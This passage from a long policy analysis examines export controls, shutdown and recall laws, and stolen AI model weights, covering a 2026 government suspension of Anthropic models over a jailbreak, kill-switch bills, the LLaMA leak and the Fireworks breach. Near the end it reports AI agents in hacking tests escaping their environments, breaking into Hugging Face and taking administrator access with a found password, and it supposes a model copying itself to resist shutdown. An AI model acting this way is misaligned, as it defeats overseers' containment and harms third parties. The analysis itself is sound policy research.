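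Anthropic thought the problem was much smaller. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the technique essentially amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if every developer had to withdraw models over flaws like this, nearly all new releases would halt. Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the concern, so it was hard for outsiders to judge who was right.

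Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models, such as Opus 4.8, stayed available.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer that had used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington. It asked the court to strike down the directive, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

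Lutnick's second letter, sent on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic then said the government had approved the model for some American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter didn't exempt anyone from the requirement for Fable 5, which returned on 1 July with stricter safeguards, 19 days after the switch-off. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, written after Kimi K3's release in mid-July, reports that Mythos was still limited to approved American institutions and that nothing about the episode had appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules.

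### Is access an export?

Commerce cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might end up with military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The second ground fits awkwardly with a ban that covered every foreigner, including, for example, a Canadian paralegal. Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on that basis.

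The bigger dispute is whether someone who gets an answer from a model has received an export. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might be trying to control: the weights, the dangerous content a model can produce, and any use of the running model. Weights are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic never sends them to its API customers, so a control on weights would affect only the foreign employees who work with the weights.

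BIS's past advice counts against treating all access as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June 2026, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the provider doesn't transfer the technology or source code. Rozenshtein points out that this is why the House thought the Remote Access Security Act was necessary.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the word "release", on which the deemed-export rule depends. BIS explained in 2016 that being able to access a technology counts as a release only if the person learns something about the technology itself. A Fable user sees answers but never the weights, the architecture or the source code. The essay concludes that calling this a release is "a considerable stretch".

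Commerce's best reply is probably that access makes distillation possible. Harvard Law Review answers by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer turns into object code it can run. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from object code to something like the source, but the regulations still exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. If difficult extraction doesn't make object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chat with Fable a release.

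That argument is strong for an ordinary customer but weaker for an operator who uses thousands of accounts solely for extraction, to train a rival model. A rule aimed at such operators would have a better legal basis than a ban on all foreigners, but it would need a way to tell them apart from ordinary customers.

The November rule covers remote access to chips, not to models, so it doesn't settle the question. WilmerHale describes it as a significant exception to BIS's long-standing guidance on cloud computing. A more limited control on models could take a similar form, with a published threshold, a list of affected countries and a comment period.

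### When the answer is the export

A narrower approach is to regulate individual answers from a model. An answer can be controlled technology if it contains, for example, detailed instructions for making a guidance system. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law already covers such answers. The regulations on dual-use technology, which has civilian and military uses, and the separate rules for weapons both define controlled information by its content, regardless of who or what wrote it.

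The Law Reform Institute worked with an expert in the weapons rules to test models from four leading American developers. Using plain questions and no jailbreaks, the testers got every model to produce information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category of weapon. The test did not measure how often this happens, and nobody built anything to check whether the answers were correct.

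An exemption for published information covers much of a chatbot's output, since models learn largely from public text. Just Security gives reasons why it doesn't cover everything. A model can combine scattered facts into something nobody has published, and answering one user doesn't count as publishing it. Some training data may also fall outside the legal definition of published information.

The article treats the company that develops and runs a closed model as the exporter, because it decides who gets access and what safeguards to use. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the company can be liable even if a user tricked the model. But the company can't check every answer, because whether an answer needs a licence depends on its technical content, which can take an expert hours to assess, and on the user's nationality and location, which a user can fake.

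Theft changes who the exporter is. If a foreign intelligence service runs a stolen copy on its own machines, the answers are produced abroad, so there may be no export to regulate. If a gang runs the copy on rented servers in Texas and sells access to customers overseas, the gang is probably the exporter. The reason for holding the developer responsible is that it decides who gets access, and in both cases it no longer does. Output rules might still encourage developers to remove dangerous knowledge during training, which would make a stolen copy less useful, but not if developers can comply by filtering answers on their own servers.

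### The same letter after a theft

The June order worked within hours because Anthropic, or cloud companies under contract to it, ran every known copy of the weights, so Lutnick had to address the order only to Anthropic. If someone had copied the weights before 12 June, the order's effects would have been very uneven.

| Who is using the model | Effect of the 12 June letter |
|---|---|
| Customer abroad | Loses access within hours |
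| American customer | Loses access too, because Anthropic can't separate users by nationality |
| Foreign employee of Anthropic | Loses access, though the second letter later restores it for Mythos 5 |
| Foreign agency with a stolen copy | None, because the letter binds only Anthropic |
| Gang with a stolen copy on rented American servers | None, unless officials find the servers and act against their owner |

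The thief would also have had no need for the jailbreak that worried the government, since Fable's classifiers don't travel with the weights.

Consider the invented thief from the example about staged release, who needed 20 days to get his copy running. Suppose he copied the weights on 9 June, the day of the launch, and started using them on 29 June. Without the letter, a defender with access to Mythos 5 would have had all 20 days to find and fix flaws. With the letter, an American defender approved on 26 June would have had

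3 days (9 to 12 June) + 3 days (26 to 29 June) = 6 days.

A defender abroad, such as one of Anthropic's foreign Glasswing partners, would have had only the first three, because the exemption covered only approved American organisations. The foreign partners may have kept access to the older Mythos Preview, since Anthropic said its other models weren't affected.

The order could still have been the right response to a jailbreak. Switching off Fable stopped anyone from using the technique through the public service, which mattered if Sacks was right about the danger, and no theft was known. But officials who use such a letter are betting that no copy exists outside the developer's control. If they learned that a thief had a copy, it might be better to restore access for defenders at once while keeping the public service closed.

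BIS could still write to others, such as a cloud company hosting a stolen copy or a supplier about to sell chips to whoever holds it. Such letters would be closer to the usual purpose of is-informed letters, which is to stop sales to a named party. To send them, BIS would need to know who has the copy and where it is running, whereas for the June letter it only needed to know how to contact Anthropic.

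### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States has tried to control the export of software before. During the Cold War and into the 1990s, it classified strong encryption as a munition because it didn't want adversaries to have secure communications. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Federal investigators examined for about three years whether he had broken export law, then dropped the case in 1996 without charging him.

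According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the controls failed as researchers published the underlying methods, programmers shared open-source versions and industry pressed for change. The government had largely dismantled the restrictions by 2000. Gomes's argument for putting rules on hardware instead draws on this history.

Unlike a frontier model, PGP ran on an ordinary home computer. Zimmermann wanted strangers to have his program, and many software companies wanted to sell strong encryption abroad. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, want to keep their weights secret for commercial reasons, so a control on closed weights mostly requires what companies would do anyway.

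The comparison is weakest when one agency keeps a stolen copy secret, because a control can still help keep the model from everyone else. The controls that failed in the 1990s tried to stop a technique that the whole world was learning. Controls on closed weights face a similar but slower problem, as other developers catch up and publish models of similar ability.

Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser argued in Lawfare in July 2026, roughly, that the United States cannot stop the spread of frontier AI through export controls. They thought that it could regulate AI better at home without stifling competition. Their claim about export controls is convincing over several years, but less so in the months before competitors catch up, when keeping the weights in one place still makes a difference.

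### What export law can still do about stolen weights

Penalties remain most effective when the thief is an insider within reach of American courts. A wilful violation of the Export Control Reform Act can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. To convict, prosecutors would have to show that the defendant deliberately sent a controlled item abroad without a licence he knew he needed. They wouldn't need the proof about benefiting a foreign government that was missing in Linwei Ding's case.

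That charge applies only if a licence was required. A listing such as 4E091 binds everyone who handles the item, including an insider and anyone who passes the file on, while an is-informed letter binds only the company that receives it. When the government rescinded 4E091, it gave up what would have been the clearest export charge against someone who smuggles out weights. The rule on military intelligence also covers unlisted items, so knowingly sending weights to a Chinese military-intelligence unit would probably still be illegal. A sale to an ordinary foreign company might be harder to prosecute under export law, though trade-secret law would apply.

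Export rules may also stop applying to stolen weights once they are posted online, because the regulations exempt technology that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. A court might decide that a thief can't "publish" something he had no right to release. If it decided otherwise, people who downloaded the weights and sent them abroad wouldn't be breaking export law, even though the thief had broken it.

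Restrictions on recipients work even if officials cannot arrest anyone. BIS can put a company on its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence before sending it American technology. The most important loss for someone who already has stolen weights would be access to chips. As with sanctions, this would hurt a start-up built on a stolen model far more than it would hurt a spy agency.

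Security conditions help prevent theft, and a future rule could restore them without the rest of the Diffusion Rule. BIS could let developers store weights in any reasonably safe country, provided that each site met a published security level. Protecting copies kept in the United States would still require a domestic law or licence of the kind Amodei proposes.

Frequent theft would weaken the case for presuming denial of export licenses. BIS left smaller models out of 4E091 because their weights were already available worldwide. If thieves had spread a larger model just as widely, refusing to let its developer store the weights in a country such as Brazil would keep them from almost no one. One secret theft by China wouldn't justify dropping the control, because other governments and criminal groups would still lack the weights. Officials would need to know how far the copies had spread,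 and they may never learn that the weights were stolen.

### What the controls cost allies and lawful users

The June order hurt businesses that had done nothing wrong. Woodward and Rogoyski describe some that had built Fable into their daily work and had to stop in the middle of tasks. Their contracts usually offered no remedy, because the provider was obeying the law. Companies with foreign staff also risked violating the order themselves. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised them to find every internal tool that might send requests to the models, and to work out which foreign employees could reach the models through those tools. A sales platform that automatically switched to the newest Claude model could have caused a violation without anyone noticing.

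The restriction also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that this could keep the company's own researchers away from a model whose safeguards the government wanted repaired, and could drive away foreign talent in the longer run. The second letter removed that obstacle for Mythos 5 two weeks later.

At the G7 summit in June, France's President Macron warned that American companies would suffer too if Washington could switch off their models overnight. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, predicts that the episode will push other countries towards building their own models or relying on open-weight ones. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, disagrees with the more alarmed reading in Europe. He thinks the order may have been a legitimate response to a security problem or a disproportionate one, but should not be seen as a deliberate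 "kill switch" against allies. American customers also lost access, which supports his view. Still, a hospital in Lyon that relies on a single foreign supplier faces the same risk whatever Washington intended.

Chinese open-weight models are an alternative that the United States can't switch off. National Law Review reports that Chinese models handled about 61% of the text processed in mid-2026 on OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many models. Low prices explain much of that popularity, and most of it can't be a reaction to a letter sent in June. But National Law Review warns that companies subject to American export rules can break them by how they use such models. Beijing could also restrict future releases.

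Woodward and Rogoyski compare access to frontier models to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built Galileo and China built BeiDou, at great expense, partly because they couldn't be sure GPS would always be available. Woodward and Rogoyski think most countries can't afford to train frontier models at the leaders' pace, and recommend negotiated guarantees of access, open-weight models running on national hardware, and shared regional projects.

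A guarantee of access would do the most for security, because an ally's power companies could keep using the best defensive tools without anyone sending the weights abroad. The guarantee would have to hold in an emergency such as the one in June, when Washington officials treated the British and the Chinese alike. National and regional frontier models would reduce the dependence on Washington, but each would add another set of weights to guard, and their developers would often have less money and experience than the leading American companies.

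## Emergency shutdown and recall when copies exist elsewhere

Washington used export law to get two Anthropic models switched off in June 2026 because it had no statute written for ordering a shutdown. Representative Ted Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), called this an awkward use of the law. Just Security warned that Commerce may have no option except more private, one-off orders unless the government considers broader safety rules. Several bills would now create a proper shutdown power. How much that would help after a theft depends on which of three acts people mean by "shutdown":

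- A developer stops its own service, for which it needs only control of its servers.
- An authority orders a developer to stop, for which it needs a legal power and a developer within its jurisdiction.
- Somebody stops a copy that another person is running. That takes the copy's location, power over the machine or its owner, and enough speed to act before the holder duplicates the file.

"Recall" comes from product law, where a maker tries to get back goods it has already sold. A car maker can do this because each car is a single object with a registered owner, but someone who returns a file of model weights can keep a copy.

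### What the laws and bills cover

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The definition in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covers the training of a model, the model itself and all its derivatives, but only those "controlled by a developer". The bill counted unmodified copies as derivatives, including stolen ones, but the developer would have had no duty to shut down a stolen copy because the thief would control it.

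The bill would have required developers to defend their models against "advanced persistent threats", a security term for skilled and well-funded attackers. They would also have had 72 hours to report to California any theft of weights that demonstrably increased the risk of a catastrophe. After a theft, the developer could have switched off every other copy, but not the stolen one.

According to the California State Assembly's analysis, SB 1047 would also have required operators of computing clusters to know their customers and be able to shut down any resources that someone was using to train an advanced model. The bill defined a cluster as machines that can perform at least 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes tens of thousands of Nvidia H100 chips. Someone who stole a model and only ran it would not be training one, and could use a few dozen chips in a data centre too small to count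 as a cluster.

Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, which is in force, the European Commission "may request" that providers of general-purpose models "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of one of the riskiest models then offers to reduce the danger, the Commission can make that promise binding. The Act's timetable gave the Commission these powers from 2 August 2026, a year after providers' duties began. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine.

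The Act defines recall only for AI systems, although Article 93 applies the word to models. A recall is any measure meant to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use after the provider has made it available to organisations that use it. This is wider than SB 1047's shutdown because it includes customers' copies, but it still assumes that the provider supplied the copy, which is not true of a stolen one. The power to restrict "making available" also depends on supply. The Act's definition of that term, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers the supply of an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, so it does not include an intelligence agency keeping a stolen model for its own use.

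National authorities have firmer power over high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Under the European Commission's *Article 83*, if a provider doesn't correct a formal fault such as a missing safety mark, the authority itself takes steps to restrict, recall or withdraw the system. This works because the authority can find the provider and its customers.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu, a Democrat, and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the main American proposal on 23 July 2026. Their bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require the largest AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop their systems. An emergency order would work as follows:

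1. The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that a "covered incident" has occurred.
2. The Secretary orders the company to take proportionate action, which could mean suspending some accounts or shutting the system down.
3. The company carries out the order, tells users where practicable, and preserves the weights and usage records.
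4. The department verifies this through an audit, an inspection or another forensic review.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't decide within five days, the request fails, and the company can still go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day. The bill covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. For a company at that threshold, the fine would be almost 15 times its average daily income from the system.

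The revenue test excludes almost any thief. Read literally, it might also exclude the developer of a new model, because the developer earned nothing from that model the year before, though the department could adjust the definitions by rule. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill also leaves out incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but that attack began in an internal test of an unreleased model. Unreleased models are also the ones a thief would most want.

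The list of covered incidents includes a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, but not theft by a person. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* warns that a capable model might resist a shutdown by copying itself across the internet. If it succeeded, officials would face the same problem as after a theft, with a copy running on machines the developer doesn't control.

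The bill could also lead the government to shut down a service that had nothing to do with an attack. It counts conduct "unintended by a developer or operator" that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage. If a gang caused that much harm with a stolen copy, the incident might qualify because the developer didn't intend it, even though the gang did. But the Secretary can issue an order only to a covered company, and the only one involved would be the developer.

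In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January. Representative Brett Guthrie, a Republican, also supports a kill switch, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.

States have done less. The RAISE Act that New York's governor signed in December 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk (Orrick, *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law*, 2026). The amended version she signed in March mainly requires large developers to publish their safety protocols (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In September Oregon's governor ordered officials to consider a kill switch for some of the AI systems the state buys.

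The AI INSIGHT Act, a House Republican bill, would help federal agencies see and shut off AI agents on their own networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The bill wouldn't stop a stolen copy of a model, but an agency that knows which agents belong on its network is more likely to notice one that doesn't.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta tried something close to a recall in 2023. On 24 February it offered LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who requested access and agreed to a non-commercial licence. A week later someone posted a link to the whole package on the forum 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The link used BitTorrent, so there was no central host that Meta could ask to remove the files.

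At two bytes per parameter, the largest model took up 130 gigabytes. A one-gigabit line could copy it in

1.04 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 1,040 seconds,

or about 17 minutes. By 4 March a user had the smallest model running in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, as gHacks' *Brace for impact* (2023) shows. The best gaming cards of the time had 24.

Meta didn't deny the leak. Its spokesperson said "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", Boughedda reported for Investing.com. The company began asking websites to remove the files, according to Vice. On 20 March a contractor acting for Meta (2023) sent the code-sharing site GitHub a notice claiming copyright in LLaMA and naming one repository, llama-dl. Other users had copied that repository, and the contractor said most or all of the copies infringed too. GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories.

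The takedown was effective, but it came about 17 days after the leak, enough time for a single one-gigabit connection to send out the largest model some 1,400 times. The notice did not remove copies shared over BitTorrent or saved on people's hard drives.

In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley sent Meta a letter (U.S. Senate, 2023) asking how many researchers it had approved, whether it had traced where LLaMA went, and whether it had considered offering an API or a sandbox instead. They thought Meta should have known that the model would spread widely, and wrote that open models "will always be available to bad actors". The uses they listed included automating conversations on the dating app Tinder.

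They also mentioned Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers had built from LLaMA. The researchers took it offline soon after launch because it gave false and troubling answers, and they could do so because they ran the service. Alpaca may not have depended on the leak, since Stanford was the kind of institution Meta had meant to approve. But anyone with the leaked weights could build a similar chatbot that Stanford couldn't switch off. In July 2023 Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for download, which left it little reason to pursue copies of the first.

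A stolen frontier model might be easier to contain than LLaMA in one respect, because far fewer people have the chips to run a trillion parameters than had a gaming card. But it would be harder to contain if a spy agency took it, because the agency would not post a public link as LLaMA's leaker did, and Meta's contractor would have nobody to send takedown requests to.

### Measures that can reach someone else's copy

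Most of the existing measures need officials or the developer to find the copy first.

| Measure | Does it exist? | What has to happen first | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takedown notice | Yes | Somebody posts the file on a site that accepts notices | Every copy that people have downloaded |
| Seizure | Yes | Police or a court find the machine in a country that cooperates | Duplicates elsewhere |
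| Cloud company cuts off a customer | Yes, under its contract | The company learns what the customer is running | Copies on other machines |
| Sanctions and chip restrictions | Yes | Officials identify the holder | The chips that the holder already has |
| Weights locked to hardware | In parts | The developer encrypts the file before the theft | A copy that someone takes after decryption |
| Chips that refuse expired models | Only as a proposal | Chip makers build in the check | Copies on older or foreign chips |

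Takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law, depend on copyright, so they are a weak tool if model weights don't qualify for it. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* explains that a user can respond with a counter notice. GitHub doesn't judge who is right, and it restores the material within 10 to 14 days unless the claimant has gone to court. A determined user could therefore force a developer to sue to keep the weights offline, relying on a copyright it may not have.

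Seizure has a better legal basis. In extraordinary circumstances, American trade-secret law lets a judge order officers to seize property, without warning the holder, to stop a secret from spreading. Surprise matters because a holder who hears about a lawsuit can copy a file in minutes. Seizure could work against an employee with a drive at home in California, but not against a server in a country whose police won't help.

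A cloud company can act faster than a court by closing a customer's account or disconnecting a server, but it first has to know that the customer is running stolen weights. The developer could give the company a fingerprint of the file, a short code computed from its contents, to check for matches. But changing a single weight completely changes the usual kind of fingerprint, and a thief could also encrypt the file in storage. Comparing the model's answers with the original's would be harder to evade, though the company would have to inspect what its customers do.

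Governments could also turn off the data centre. In May the British Labour MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment to the UK's Cybersecurity and Resilience Bill that would let the government switch off data centres and AI models in a dire emergency, Computer Weekly reported. Unlike the American bill, this would give officials power over the machines regardless of who developed the model. But it is a crude tool, because a thief using a few dozen chips might share the building with thousands of legitimate customers. It is more useful when the government knows only which building the thief is using and the attack is serious enough to justify the disruption.

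Sanctions take longer. According to Lau and colleagues, Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, for suspected chip smuggling before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List on 23 November 2026. Politics may explain part of the delay, since the agents handed over the case after Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. Even a prompt listing would only make it harder to buy more chips, and a stolen model could keep running on chips already installed.

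### Locks and expiry dates

A developer can make a theft less useful by encrypting the weights, so that someone who copies them from storage gets only scrambled numbers. To run the model, a server would go through these steps:

1. Its chips prove, through attestation, that they are genuine and running approved software.
2. The developer's key server checks the proof and sends a key that only those chips can use.
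3. The chips decrypt the weights in protected memory and start answering requests.
4. The key expires after a set time, and the chips have to ask for a new one.

Recent Nvidia chips already offer attestation and protected memory. The weak point is decryption, because the chips must decrypt the weights to compute with them. An attacker who reads the decrypted weights from memory gets an ordinary file that runs on any suitable machine, so Thiergart and colleagues' doubts about memory isolation on Nvidia's chips apply here too. An insider who can approve software for the servers could also approve a program that writes the weights out.

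Weights can't expire on their own, because they are only numbers. The machine running them has to enforce the expiry date, and a thief will pick a machine that doesn't. This is why Gomes wants the check built into the chips. That would help against a thief with decrypted weights only once most suitable chips enforced the rule.

Key lifetime involves a trade-off. With a 24-hour key, if a developer lost control of a rented server, the model on it would normally stop within a day. But if the key server failed for longer than a day, every customer would lose the service, including any hospital that depended on it. A seven-day key would outlast most failures but give someone who stole a running server a week to extract the weights.

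Locks are therefore most useful for copies that the developer has deliberately placed with others, such as those in foreign data centres or with cloud partners. If the developer stops renewing the keys, all of these copies stop working within one key's lifetime, without anyone visiting the sites. That would make a recall order much easier to carry out for every copy the developer knows about.

### When a shutdown helps the thief

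Suppose a gang steals a model that is good at finding software flaws and uses it to attack hospitals. The companies that maintain the hospitals' software are customers of the model's developer, and they are using the same model to find and fix the flaws. If the government orders a full shutdown, those companies lose access to the model, but the gang can still run its stolen copy.

Whether the order still makes sense depends on what it prevents and what it costs. Put simply,

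net benefit = misuse prevented − ordinary benefits lost − (chance that a hostile copy exists × defence lost against it).

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that in a week a shutdown prevents 10 units of harm from misuse of the public service and costs 4 units in lost benefits. If a hostile copy exists, defenders without the model suffer 20 units of extra damage. The shutdown breaks even when the chance of a hostile copy is

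(10 − 4) ÷ 20 = 30%.

Officials should switch the model off if they think a theft is less likely than that, and keep it on if they think it is more likely. In this example, a known theft would be enough reason to keep it on, but the numbers could easily be different, and nobody has a reliable way to measure them in an emergency.

The case for keeping the official model running is strongest when a shutdown order responds to misuse by customers. If a thief has posted the weights online, criminals who lose the public service can use the stolen model, so the shutdown prevents less harm while defenders lose just as much. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) adds that shutdown orders raise concerns about continuity for businesses that rely on a model, even when nobody has stolen it.

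The developer has the strongest case for shutting down a model when the model is dangerous. A model that has started sabotaging its operators' systems is just as unsafe to use in a hospital after someone steals a copy. The developer may also need to take servers offline to remove an intruder who could steal the next model.

Theft is another reason to distrust the official model. Someone with the weights can privately test millions of inputs for ones that make the model fail, and many of those will also work on the developer's version. If a defender uses the model to check code for hidden attacks, the thief could learn to write attacks that it misses. Filters and human reviewers would catch some of them, but defenders who keep using the model need to know that their opponent can study a copy of it.

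Officials could close the public service but keep the model available to vetted defenders, which would prevent most of the misuse and preserve most of the defensive use. The Kill Switch Act would permit this, since an order can suspend particular accounts or uses. The EU's power to "restrict" a model seems broad enough too. The developer would need to prepare a list of defenders before an emergency, because sorting customers takes time, which Anthropic didn't have in June.

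The legal texts contain little guidance for officials on this decision. SB 1047 directed developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, and the Kill Switch Act directs the department to consider the same risk when writing its rules. Neither mentions that an attacker might be running a copy. Lawmakers could easily add that consideration, but developers would have an incentive to abuse it. A company facing an order could claim that somebody had stolen its model and that its customers needed the service to defend themselves. Officials or an independent investigator would have to check the logs before officials accepted the claim.

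They would also have to guard against the opposite abuse, in which an administration in a dispute with a developer could use a theft as a reason to close the company's service, even if the closure mainly hurt the people defending against the thief. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* calls it "the catch" that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power.

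Reporting deadlines affect the quality of a shutdown decision because a government can't weigh a theft it doesn't know about. If a thief needs 20 days to get a copy running and the developer notices the theft on the first day, SB 1047's 72-hour deadline would have left officials at least 17 days to decide who should keep access. The Kill Switch Act's 15-day deadline would leave as few as five days, and only if the bill's list of incidents that companies must report were expanded to include theft.

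## How hard frontier weights are to steal

How far governments should rewrite their AI rules to account for stolen models depends partly on how easy the weights are to steal. Nothing made public by early December 2026 shows that theft is cheap or routine, for example that a criminal gang could get a leading closed model's weights for a few thousand dollars, or that spy agencies usually have a copy soon after training ends. Criminals routinely steal access to models, and in October they accessed some customers' unfinished models at a hosting company. But nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of weights from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

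That is less reassuring than it sounds, because outsiders have got into various other systems at these companies, and a state that had stolen the weights would probably keep quiet.

### What thieves have taken so far

| What the intruders got | Known cases | How common it is |
|---|---|---|
| Use of someone else's model | Stolen API keys, hijacked servers | Routine, with its own resellers |
| Customers' models on a hosting company's machines | Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Rare in public |
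| A developer's code, documents or messages | Google in 2022–23, OpenAI in 2023 and 2026 | Several cases |
| Weights of a leading model | Leaks at Meta and Mistral | No confirmed theft from a developer of leading closed models |

Only the first row is clearly cheap and routine. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) cites Google and Mandiant's finding that thieves had run up more than $100,000 in charges in a single day. Some gangs now only break in and pass the access on to others, who resell it. Help Net Security reports that a Symantec decoy made to look like an unprotected AI service received over 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, most of them from people looking for open models or trying stolen keys.

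People who steal access to a model also get the use of the victim's chips, but people who steal its weights have to find their own chips to run it. Criminals may therefore have little use for weights and not steal them even where they could, so the lack of known thefts by gangs doesn't prove that developers' defences are good.

### The breaches at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI, a start-up in California, gives more than 10,000 business customers access to AI models and the computers to run and train them. Intruders got in twice in October 2026. On 6 October the company discovered that someone had used its internal credentials to read secrets, such as access keys, that customers had stored for testing jobs. On 23 October attackers attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day they used the provider to reach those machines and run a job of their own,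 which exposed more customer data. Fireworks detected the second intrusion the same day, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026).

At first Fireworks said it had no evidence that anyone had reached customers' models. A month later it updated its notice, which TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* quotes, to say it had found an impact on "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. "Incomplete" could mean models still in training or files that the intruders only partly copied. 杨 takes it to mean unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers, and the Russian business outlet Инк also lists weights among the exposed data.

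Fireworks linked the first breach to a well-known criminal group that works for money, but did not name it. The company gave no information about who was behind the second, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), though Greig attributes both to cybercriminals. Fireworks thinks the attackers wanted model access they could resell, so any weights they got were probably a by-product.

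Several well-known customers were among the victims:

- Uber is notifying almost 150,000 drivers that thieves took personal data, including driving licence numbers.
- Notion, which makes workplace software, said the breach affected less than 1% of its workspaces. It disconnected its systems from Fireworks.
- Cursor, the coding tool, said an intruder had obtained an access key that it had given to Fireworks, and had then used other exposed credentials to publish a malicious extension. Cursor blocked the last activity on 1 November.

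The Fireworks breach shows that ordinary criminals can reach weights on a hosting company's machines, but it is a poor guide to how well OpenAI or Anthropic protects its best model. A hosting company has to let thousands of customers upload, train and test their own models, while a frontier developer can allow far fewer ways to reach its most valuable weights. Frontier developers do rent machines from cloud companies, however, and a thief could get in through one of those companies as the Fireworks attackers did.

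### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence that AI systems can break into an AI company without a person directing each step. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, an internal hacking evaluation, with some of their safeguards removed. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports OpenAI's account that the models became "hyperfocused" on getting the test's solution. They used a lot of computing power, found a previously unknown flaw in software on OpenAI's own network, and reached the open internet from the test environment.

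The agents got into Hugging Face through the system that processes datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how they collected credentials and moved into several internal groups of servers over a weekend, in many thousands of actions. They reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services used. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models, datasets or apps, and it checked that the software it publishes was clean. On 16 July it was still working out whether they had touched partners' or customers' data.

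The finding about public models concerns tampering and is weak evidence about theft, because anyone can download those models anyway. Hugging Face has to process files from strangers as part of its business, which makes it easier to attack than a server that only holds weights. The attackers also had an unreleased model, loosened safeguards and a developer's supply of chips, advantages that few criminals have.

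OpenAI's side of the incident is more relevant to weight theft because its test environment was supposed to contain the models and failed. The weights themselves may be much better protected, but stopping a model from reaching the internet is similar to stopping a file from reaching it.

Anthropic had comparable failures. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that, according to the company's prospectus, four of its models got into real systems during tests, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. Someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. In one case the model found a stored password and used it to become an administrator of another organisation's system. This took persistence more than unusual skill, and a careful defender wouldn't have left the password there.

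### Break-ins at the leading developers

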